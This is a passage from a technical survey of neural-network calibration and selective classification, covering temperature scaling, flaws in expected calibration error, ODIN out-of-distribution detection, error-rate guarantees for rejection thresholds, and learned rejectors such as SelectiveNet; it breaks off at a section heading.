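In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of that time were well calibrated without correction, unlike naive Bayes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old network design with a newer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, misclassified 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9%. A ResNet with 110 layers misclassified only 28% but had an ECE of 16.5%, because its confidence was far above its accuracy.

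They trace this to training with the negative log-likelihood. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. In the example above, if the first class is correct, doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 without changing the answer. On new inputs, where the network still makes mistakes, the extra confidence is unjustified. A network with more layers or more filters per layer has more capacity to lower its loss this way, and ECE rose with both in their experiments.

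Two changes in training practice also affected calibration. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, worsened the calibration of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had become less common. When the researchers increased it in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the level of weight decay that gave the best accuracy.

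The trade-off was visible within a single training run. Late in training on CIFAR-100, the test error of a 110-layer ResNet fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on the same test images got worse. The network was overfitting its probabilities but not its choice of class. The researchers say they can't claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration. But the late stage of that run explains why developers who judged networks by accuracy would have ended up with overconfident ones.

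### How well the corrections worked

Guo and colleagues tested the corrections on 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. The table gives the ECE for five of them, calculated with 15 bins. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and 20 News contains news articles on 20 topics.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
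|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 2.66% | 4.99% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 4.36% | 4.77% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 4.34% | 5.22% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.58% | 0.81% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.0% |
| Averaging network, 20 News | 8.02% | 3.6% | 5.52% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.1% |

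Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was a set of Reuters articles on which the network was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all the methods in ten of the 15 image cases. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

Matrix scaling can reproduce the effect of any temperature, so its failure must come from overfitting. It fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100, and about a million parameters to 25,000 images for ImageNet. It works on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and requires only 110 parameters. Vector scaling can learn a different multiplier for each class, but it learned nearly the same one for all of them, which suggests that these networks were overconfident by about the same factor in every class.

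The binning methods also reduced accuracy. Histogram binning raised the ResNet-152's error on ImageNet from 22% to 48% because it corrected each of the 1,000 classes separately, which often changed the top-ranked class. Isotonic regression raised the error by less than one percentage point.

### One temperature for every input

All these results assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. The fitted T corrects the average overconfidence on inputs like those in the held-out set, and unfamiliar inputs play no part in choosing it. (Experiments on shifted test data followed from 2019.)

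In the ape-and-bear example, no temperature can give the gorilla and the house number different confidences, because the gap between the two logits is the same for both inputs. At T = 2, both confidences fall from 0.95 to 0.82. Vector and matrix scaling could in principle give the house number a different confidence because its logits are low, but doing so would not improve the fit if the held-out data contain only apes and bears.

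A single temperature can also fail on familiar inputs. Chidambaram and Ge proved in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) that it leaves some networks badly calibrated when classes overlap, as they do for ambiguous inputs.

Their simplest case has k classes arranged in pairs along a line. Each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the second interval of each pair starts a distance α after the first. Where the two overlap, the correct output is 50% for each class of the pair and zero for all the others. The proof assumes that the network fits every training example by a wide margin, that it gives the remaining classes similar logits, and that its logits change little close to a training example. Because examples of both classes are mixed in the overlap, the network confidently predicts the class of a nearby training example there.

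Suppose there are 100 classes, and the network gives its predicted class a high logit and the other 99 the same lower logit. Where two classes overlap, the network is right half the time, so the best temperature reduces its confidence to 50%. The other 99 classes split the remaining 50% equally, so the one real alternative gets about 0.5%. Temperature scaling can't raise that class above the other 98, because dividing equal logits by T leaves them equal.

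The theorem measures calibration error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full list of predicted probabilities with the true one. Even if T is chosen with perfect knowledge of the true probabilities, the error is at least of order

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

It therefore grows with the number of classes, as it would for a classifier that gave every class the same probability. Chidambaram and Ge extend the result to inputs with many dimensions. They also prove that, under further assumptions, training with a version of Mixup instead keeps the error below a constant however much the classes overlap. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of training inputs, with the labels averaged in the same proportions.

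This is consistent with the low ECEs in the table, because ECE measures calibration only for the top class. In the example with 100 classes, predictions made with 50% confidence are right half the time, so the ECE is zero. If all errors are equally bad, Chow's rule also needs only the top probability. The missing alternative matters when some errors are worse than others, as in Chow's 1957 version, or when a doctor wants to know which second diagnosis to consider.

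The proof is stronger evidence than the accompanying experiments. On simulated data with two almost identical classes, the network with temperature scaling had an average negative log-likelihood of 4.30, compared with 0.82 for Mixup. But a very large T would have given each class a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. The fitting procedure evidently stopped far from the best temperature, so the comparison exaggerates how badly temperature scaling performs at its best.

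### Newer networks

Later networks could be accurate without being overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which adapt a design first used for language, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, unlike a ResNet. Within most families, larger networks were still slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the differences between families were greater.

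The amount of training data doesn't explain those differences. Three versions of one ResNet, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, had ECEs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters most, but they did not determine which part of it is responsible.

By 2025 some leading image networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 9.4% against 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%. It can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because a T below 1 raises confidence.

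Guo and colleagues' account may still be right about the networks they studied. Newer training methods include stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme outputs and, by Guo and colleagues' reasoning, should lower confidence. Hekler and colleagues did not test that explanation separately. They found that temperature scaling is no longer the best simple correction. A form of isotonic regression that preserves the predicted class, and another method based on smooth curves, gave lower ECEs for every network they tried. The ranking of networks also changed on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new. Developers therefore have to measure calibration on their own network and data, and can't even assume whether the network will be overconfident or underconfident.

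### What ECE can hide

Most of these findings rely on ECE, which, according to Valdenegro-Toro, papers still usually report. Its bins only approximate the gap between confidence and accuracy at each exact confidence value, and they introduce two errors in opposite directions.

Wide bins make ECE too low, as they did for the ten example predictions. Small samples make it too high. Take 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all with a confidence of 0.8. By chance alone, the fraction that turns out right will differ from 80% by about three points on average, and ECE counts this as miscalibration. With 25 predictions the average difference is about six points. For the squared gap in a bin of n predictions, Minderer and colleagues give the excess as

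$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Var[A] is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more accurate classifier gets a smaller penalty. The effect can reverse a conclusion. Among ResNets of different sizes and training lengths, the more accurate ones were better calibrated or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

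Guo and colleagues' main result holds despite this criticism. If a perfectly calibrated classifier spread 10,000 predictions evenly over 15 bins, chance would produce an ECE of about 1%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, a much larger difference. The difference between 1.26% and vector scaling's 1.32% is too small to show that either method is better.

Unbinned ECE has a different defect. It can jump after a negligible change in the forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day and it rains on half the days, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and ECE is zero. Changing the forecast to 50.001% on the days when it will rain and 49.999% on the others raises ECE to almost 50%, because it always rains after the higher forecast and never after the lower one. Gopalan and Hu describe alternatives that avoid such jumps, but say that no known measure has every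 desirable property.

Better estimators of ECE help, but they have limits. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises steadily from bin to bin. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting a correction on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves predictions on another part. A poor correction then makes the estimate too low, but noise no longer inflates it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can guarantee a reliable estimate of squared ECE from a finite sample.

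ECE is also an average, so a large error in one bin can have little effect on it. Maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin, but it depends even more on how the bins are drawn. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a method that averages over many ways of binning cut the ECE from 4.6% to 0.54% but raised the maximum error from 34% to 73%. Guo and colleagues consider the maximum unsuitable for small test sets.

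Neither measure shows whether a classifier is calibrated on particular groups of inputs. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a classifier that predicts disease risk and is calibrated over all patients but not for those with a certain medical history. If these patients are 1% of the total and the classifier is overconfident about them by 50 percentage points, they add at most half a percentage point to its ECE.

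## 2016–2018: Rejecting inputs by the network's own confidence

A network's top probability can be far too high and still be useful for rejection, as long as it tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on images, text and speech. They measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated right from wrong predictions on ordinary test data, and ordinary test data from inputs of another kind. The table gives some of their AUROC results.

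| Network trained on | Right vs wrong | Unfamiliar inputs | Familiar vs unfamiliar | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 93% | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 87% | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 82% | product reviews | 95% | 62% |
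| Posts from 15 newsgroups | 89% | posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text, part of speech of each word | 96% | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| The same newspaper text | 96% | weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The probabilities themselves were misleading, since the digit network averaged 86% confidence when it was wrong and 91% on images of random noise. But its confidence on ordinary digits was usually even higher, so ranking inputs by confidence worked. It worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data, as the weblogs resembled newspaper text.

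According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed that a separate model of the input density isn't always necessary. A classifier's own outputs carry some information about whether an input is familiar, even without training for that purpose.

Some of these tests give credit for rejections that an operator might not want. The film-review classifier may well label a product review correctly, since both kinds of review can be positive or negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an extreme case in a network that recognised speech sounds. Background noise such as traffic raised its error rate only from 29.7% to an average of 30.4%. The maximum softmax probability separated clean from distorted recordings with an average AUROC of 80%. An "abnormality module", which they trained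 to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise, reached 97% on noises not used in training. Rejecting everything the module flagged would still have prevented few additional errors.

### Raising the temperature to 1,000

A method with a high AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar inputs. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 other classes. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 95.3%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 34.7% of the TinyImageNet images.

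The ODIN method reduced that share to 4.3% without retraining the network. It divides the logits by a high temperature, usually 1,000, and slightly adjusts the input before computing the score.

To see why a high temperature helps, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. The maximum softmax probability at temperature T is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

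When T is large, every $\Delta_i/T$ is small, and $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ is approximately $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$. With K classes, this gives

$$S \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

Here $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. The score rises with $U_1 - U_2/2T$. Since $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, if two inputs have the same average gap, the one whose other logits are more spread out gets a lower score. This penalty shrinks as T grows, until the score depends almost entirely on the average gap.

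Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have a larger average gap between the highest logit and the others, which raises their confidence score, but also more spread among those other logits, which lowers it. They suggest the spread is larger because some known classes resemble each other. For example, a photograph of a dog produces a fairly high logit for "cat" and very low ones for "car" and "truck".

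Suppose a network with these four classes produces the logits 10, 8, 0 and 0 for a dog, and 10, 4, 4 and 4 for an unfamiliar object. At T = 1 its confidence is 88% for the dog and 99% for the object, because only the dog has a second logit close to the highest. But the average gap between the highest logit and the others is larger for the dog, at 7.3 compared with 6. At T = 1,000 the confidence is 25.14% for the dog and 25.11% for the object, so a threshold between the two accepts the dog and rejects the object.

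This reordering requires at least three classes. With two, as in the ape-and-bear example, the score depends on a single gap, so changing T can't alter the order.

ODIN's temperature has a different purpose from a calibration temperature, which is fitted to make probabilities match accuracy on familiar inputs. At T = 1,000, a ten-class network with an average gap of 10 has a confidence of only 10.1%, even if it is right 95% of the time. That figure is useless as a probability, but ODIN uses only the order of the scores. Raising the temperature above 100 changed detection little, and Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

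### Adjusting the input and choosing the settings

Before computing the score, ODIN changes every input value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \log S$ measures how sensitive the score is to each input value. For a small ε, the adjustment raises log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones with the same score, so the adjustment moves the two groups' scores further apart. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. The system uses the adjusted image only for the score and classifies the original, so accepted images keep their predicted class.

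The table gives results for one network design, DenseNet. The middle columns show the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Accepted, plain confidence | Accepted, ODIN | AUROC, plain → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 70.4% → 90.7% |
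| CIFAR-100 | random noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 81.8% → 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% | 89.0% → 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% | 76.1% → 76.7% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |

ODIN brought large gains on images that differed clearly from the training data, but it barely helped with new classes of the same general kind. In one case, a network trained on apples but not on red peppers produced similar outputs for an apple and a red pepper. Temperature scaling cannot separate two images whose logits are nearly the same.

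Liang and colleagues chose T and ε for each row of these results using 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test images. An operator usually has no such sample, but in their tests, settings chosen on other data also worked fairly well. With the CIFAR-10 network, settings chosen on random noise worked as well on the cropped TinyImageNet images as settings chosen on those images. In the worst case, using settings from a different dataset raised the share of shrunken TinyImageNet images that ODIN accepted from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% for plain confidence.

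But all the datasets in that check were quite different from CIFAR-10. For the 20 held-out classes, the best temperature was 1, and the best ε was a tenth of the value for TinyImageNet. The best settings therefore depend on which unfamiliar inputs appear, much as the density threshold in distance rejection depends on how common those inputs are.

ODIN also rejects many ambiguous inputs. With the threshold set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the network correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted images and 82% of the rejected ones.

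### A threshold with a guarantee

Even with a good ranking, the operator must choose a threshold. The obvious method is to take the most lenient one whose error rate on held-out data is within the target, but with many candidates, this favours thresholds whose error rates are low by luck. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this method with 200 labelled examples and a 5% target. The chosen threshold's error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials.

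Geifman and El-Yaniv instead compare the target with an upper bound on the error rate. The operator supplies m labelled examples, a target for the selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n examples that the threshold accepts and the k errors among them.
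3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. The bound is therefore the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely. Dividing δ by the number of steps keeps the probability that any of the bounds is wrong below δ.

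Suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled examples, a target error rate of 5% and δ = 5%. The search has ten steps, so each gets a failure probability of 0.5%. The first threshold accepts 500 examples. If 20 are misclassified, the observed error rate is 4%, but the upper bound on the true error rate is 6.8%, so the threshold fails. The next threshold accepts 250 examples. With three errors, the observed rate is 1.2% and the bound is 4.3%, so it passes, and the search moves to a threshold that accepts 375. The bound is further above the observed rate when fewer examples are accepted, so a threshold must accept at least 104 to pass, even with no errors.

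The calculation uses only the number of errors, so the guarantee holds for any confidence score, though a poor score reduces coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the maximum softmax probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, when the system answered 60% of inputs, the error rate was about 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

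They then ran the search with δ = 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while answering 78.6% of the test images. On ImageNet, with a 2% target, a ResNet-50 answered 59.4% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong, counting an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five most probable. When only the most probable class counted, coverage was 48.8% at a 5% target. The error rate on test images stayed below the computed bound in every experiment.

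### Other kinds of limit

Later methods extend such guarantees to losses other than the error rate. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider any loss that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. If λ sets the degree of caution, $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on n labelled examples and B is the largest possible loss, their method chooses the smallest λ for which

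$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next input is then at most α. The calculation in effect uses the worst possible loss for that input. In one experiment, a system marked the pixels of an image that might belong to a polyp in the gut, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. With a 10% target and 1,000 labelled images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

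This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits how often that happens.

Selective risk doesn't meet the condition on the loss, because a stricter threshold can raise it. An operator could instead limit released mistakes as a share of all inputs, which a stricter threshold never raises. With 999 labelled examples and a 2% limit, the formula becomes (k + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.02, which allows up to 19 released mistakes among those examples.

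Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk itself, with a looser guarantee:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) \le \alpha + \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

In this formula, K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one example is removed, not the number of classes. With 999 examples and an average K of 3, a 5% target becomes a guarantee of about 5.6%.

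*Learn then Test* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) places no such condition on the loss. It treats "the risk at this threshold is above the target" as a hypothesis and looks for thresholds where a test on the data rejects it. If an operator tests from the strictest threshold to the most lenient and stops at the first failure to reject, each test can use all of δ instead of a share of it.

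Their method can also enforce several limits at once. One experiment used ODIN's score to reject unfamiliar images and returned a set of possible classes for the rest. The researchers limited false rejections of CIFAR-10 images to 5% and sets that missed the true class to 1%. The system rejected more than 99% of a sample of ImageNet images, but the guarantee covered only the two CIFAR-10 limits. The 99% was measured on one kind of unfamiliar image, and the rejection rate could be much lower on another.

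### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require the labelled examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population, which Geifman and El-Yaniv assume, are exchangeable. If the examples and inputs are exchangeable, a new input is no more likely to be difficult than any of the labelled examples, so the average loss on those examples helps estimate the loss on the new input.

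Unfamiliar inputs violate this assumption. Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier has a guaranteed selective risk of at most 5% on photographs of apes and bears, but a tenth of the inputs it answers in use are house numbers. Every answer to a house number is wrong, so the overall selective risk can reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. The confidence threshold limits this increase only if the classifier happens to give house numbers low confidence.

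Weighting the labelled examples can repair some mismatches. If dim photographs are twice as common in use as in the held-out data, each dim example can count double. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control remains valid under covariate shift with the correct weights. But weighting can't help with a kind of input that the held-out data don't contain at all. For arbitrary shifts, they prove only that the expected loss is at most

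$$\alpha + B\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{TV}(Z_i, Z_{n+1})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. $Z_i$ is a labelled example and $Z_{n+1}$ is the new input with its label. With 1,000 examples, distances of only 0.001 each add up to B, the largest possible loss, so the bound is no longer useful.

To measure what happens when exchangeability fails, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of inputs that differed in error rate and in how well the score detected errors. They set thresholds with a binomial bound, a 10% target and a permitted failure rate of 10%. When all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data, the thresholds met the target in all 100 trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 27 thresholds missed it.

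They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images, where failures depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. With a 20% target, the threshold never failed when the test data included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. The detector worked poorly on those generators, but this didn't show in an average over the calibration data.

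Zhou and Wang also used a stricter rule, computing a separate threshold for each calibration group and applying the most cautious one. In the simulation, this cut the failures from 27 to one, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The rule still has no guarantee for a new group, which may be harder than any of the calibration groups.

### Confidence and feature distance in a 2026 test

Guaranteed coverage is also a practical way to compare scores. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and tested whether distance from the training classes could improve on plain confidence. For each image, Gogulapati measured how far the network's features (the 512 numbers from which it computes its logits) were from the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class.

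The other basic scores were the maximum softmax probability and entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Gogulapati also trained two correctness scorers on 1,000 labelled images, each a logistic regression that predicted the probability of error from several scores. The last three columns of the table show how many test images each method could classify with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, given 250, 500 or 1,000 calibration images.

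| Score | AUROC | AURC | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.3% | 0.009 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 0.009 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Both combined | 92.4% | 0.009 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 82.2% | 0.018 | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three combined | 88.1% | 0.014 | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the combined score worse. When the system answered only the half of the test images that it ranked highest, it made 8 errors using entropy and 34 using all three scores combined. Gogulapati suggests that most confident predictions have nearly identical softmax scores, so even a little noise from the distance can reorder them. The logistic regression was also fitted to predict error probabilities, which is a different goal from ranking. Neither explanation has been tested directly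 yet.

A poor ranking was especially harmful because the calibration sets were small. Gogulapati computed bounds for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and required all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, so each bound could fail with a probability of only 0.05/315. At that level, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted images with no errors to meet the 5% target. With 250 calibration images, a score has to rank more than two thirds of them ahead of its first mistake. The confidence scores met this requirement, but distance and the three-score combination did not.

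Despite its name, ShiftGuard did not test shifted data. The experiment used one training run on one dataset, with a distance that ignores correlations between features. The result is evidence against adding this distance to catch mistakes on familiar images. Distance could still help with unfamiliar images, where the network's confidence may be unjustifiably high.

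## 2016–2019: Training a model to predict the classifier's mistakes

The maximum softmax probability and ODIN's score both come from a network trained only to classify. Between 2016 and 2019, several groups also trained the decision to reject an input, using labelled examples that the classifier got right or wrong.

### When no threshold on the classifier's output works

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, proposed learning two functions together. The sign of h(x) gives the class, −1 or +1, and the system rejects the input when r(x) is zero or less. With d as the cost of a rejection, the loss on an example with label y is

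$$L = \mathbb{1}[y\,h(x) \le 0]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + d\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0]$$

Using a confidence threshold γ is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ. By Chow's rule, this is sufficient if h is derived from the true class probabilities. It can fail when h must be chosen from a limited family of functions, such as linear functions.

Their example uses a single measurement, x. To put numbers on it, suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Below 4 the labels are random, between 4 and 6 they are always −1, and above 6 they are always +1. A classifier that can draw only one boundary does best with h(x) = x − 6. All its mistakes lie below 4, where it is wrong half the time. But its output is farther from zero at x = 1, where the label is random, than at x = 5, where the classifier is always right.

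With d = 0.2, answering every input and rejecting every input both give an average loss of 0.20. Every confidence threshold in between gives a higher loss, because it rejects the correct answers near the boundary first. A separate rejector, r(x) = x − 4, reduces the loss to 0.08, although it is no more complicated than the classifier.

A more flexible classifier wouldn't need the second function, since it could output 50% everywhere below 4. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) summarises the argument by saying that rejecting by confidence is in general suboptimal unless the learned classifier is the best possible one. Deep networks are much more flexible than a straight line, so the example doesn't carry over to them directly. But their probabilities can still be wrong, and a second function might learn where they are wrong.

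The loss L jumps between values, which makes it hard to minimise. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with a convex upper bound:

$$\max\left\{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(r(x) - y\,h(x)\bigr),\;\; d\left(1 - \frac{r(x)}{1-2d}\right),\;\; 0\right\}$$

They proved that, with no limit on the choice of h and r, minimising this bound gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. They then compared the learned rejector with a method that thresholds the classifier's own output, on seven small datasets with d = 0.25. The learned rejector had the lower average cost on six. On a dataset of skin colours, it reduced the average cost from 0.158 to 0.043. On the seventh, a dataset of liver patients, it rejected 98% of the inputs, so its average cost was about the same as that of rejecting everything. On a diabetes dataset, when both methods rejected 70% of the inputs, the error rate on the remaining inputs was 4.3%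 for the learned rejector and 11.2% for the threshold.

### Hints at a price

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, added a confidence output c, between 0 and 1, to an ordinary deep classifier. During training, c controls how much of the correct answer the network receives as a hint. If p is the network's list of class probabilities and y is the correct list, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the training loss uses the mixture

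$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$$

A low c brings the mixture close to the correct answer, but it also adds a penalty of −λ log c. With $p_y$ as the probability the network gives the true class, the total loss is

$$L = -\log\bigl(c\,p_y + 1 - c\bigr) - \lambda \log c$$

The table gives this loss for λ = 0.5, for an example the network gets badly wrong and one it gets right.

| Confidence c | Loss when $p_y$ = 0.1 | Loss when $p_y$ = 0.9 |
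|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hint) | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

For the wrong answer, a confidence of 0.37 gives the lowest loss. For the right answer, any hint costs more than it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best confidence in general:

$$c = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right\}$$

The best c therefore rises with the probability of the true class, until that probability reaches 1/(1 + λ). A new input has no label, so the confidence output has to estimate from the input alone how well the network is likely to classify it.

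In the basic version, the confidence often drifted to 1 for every example, so DeVries and Taylor kept adjusting λ to hold the average penalty −log c near a fixed budget, usually 0.3. Some networks also relied on hints instead of learning difficult class boundaries, which DeVries and Taylor fixed by giving hints for only half of each training batch.

They tested the score on unfamiliar images that they had not used in training. The baseline was the maximum softmax probability of similar networks trained without hints. For three designs of CIFAR-10 network, the score raised the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from five collections of other photographs from 94.1% to 95.3%, from 92.9% to 95.7% and from 93.9% to 97.1%. For the third design, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted 19.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 41.6% for the baseline. Combined with an input adjustment like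 ODIN's, the score beat ODIN in five of six comparisons.

However, the collections differed clearly from CIFAR-10, and ODIN also did well on such inputs. The collections did not include new classes of the same general kind as those in CIFAR-10.

### Training for a chosen coverage

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes a network that learns which inputs to answer while it learns to classify them. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer five of ten questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network that will reject a fifth of its inputs does not need to use any of its capacity to classify them.

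The network has one output for the class and another, g(x), between 0 and 1, for whether to answer. If $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on example i and t is the target coverage, the selective part of the training loss is

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + 32\,\max\Bigl\{0,\; t - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g(x_i)\Bigr\}^2$$

The first term is the average loss on the examples the network would answer. Training on this term alone would encourage the network to answer only a few easy ones. The second term penalises coverage below the target. With a target of 80%, the penalty is 0.08 at a coverage of 75% and 1.28 at 60%.

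A third output classifies every training example, and its ordinary classification loss makes up half of the total loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv discard this output after training but consider it essential, because without it the network would concentrate on a fraction of the examples before it had learned useful features, and could easily pick the wrong ones.

A network trained for one coverage level did about as well at a nearby level as a network trained for that level. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 90% coverage and then restricted to 80% by a stricter threshold got 0.79% of its answers wrong. One trained for 80% got 0.86% wrong, a difference within the experimental noise. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%.

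### An abstention class with a payoff

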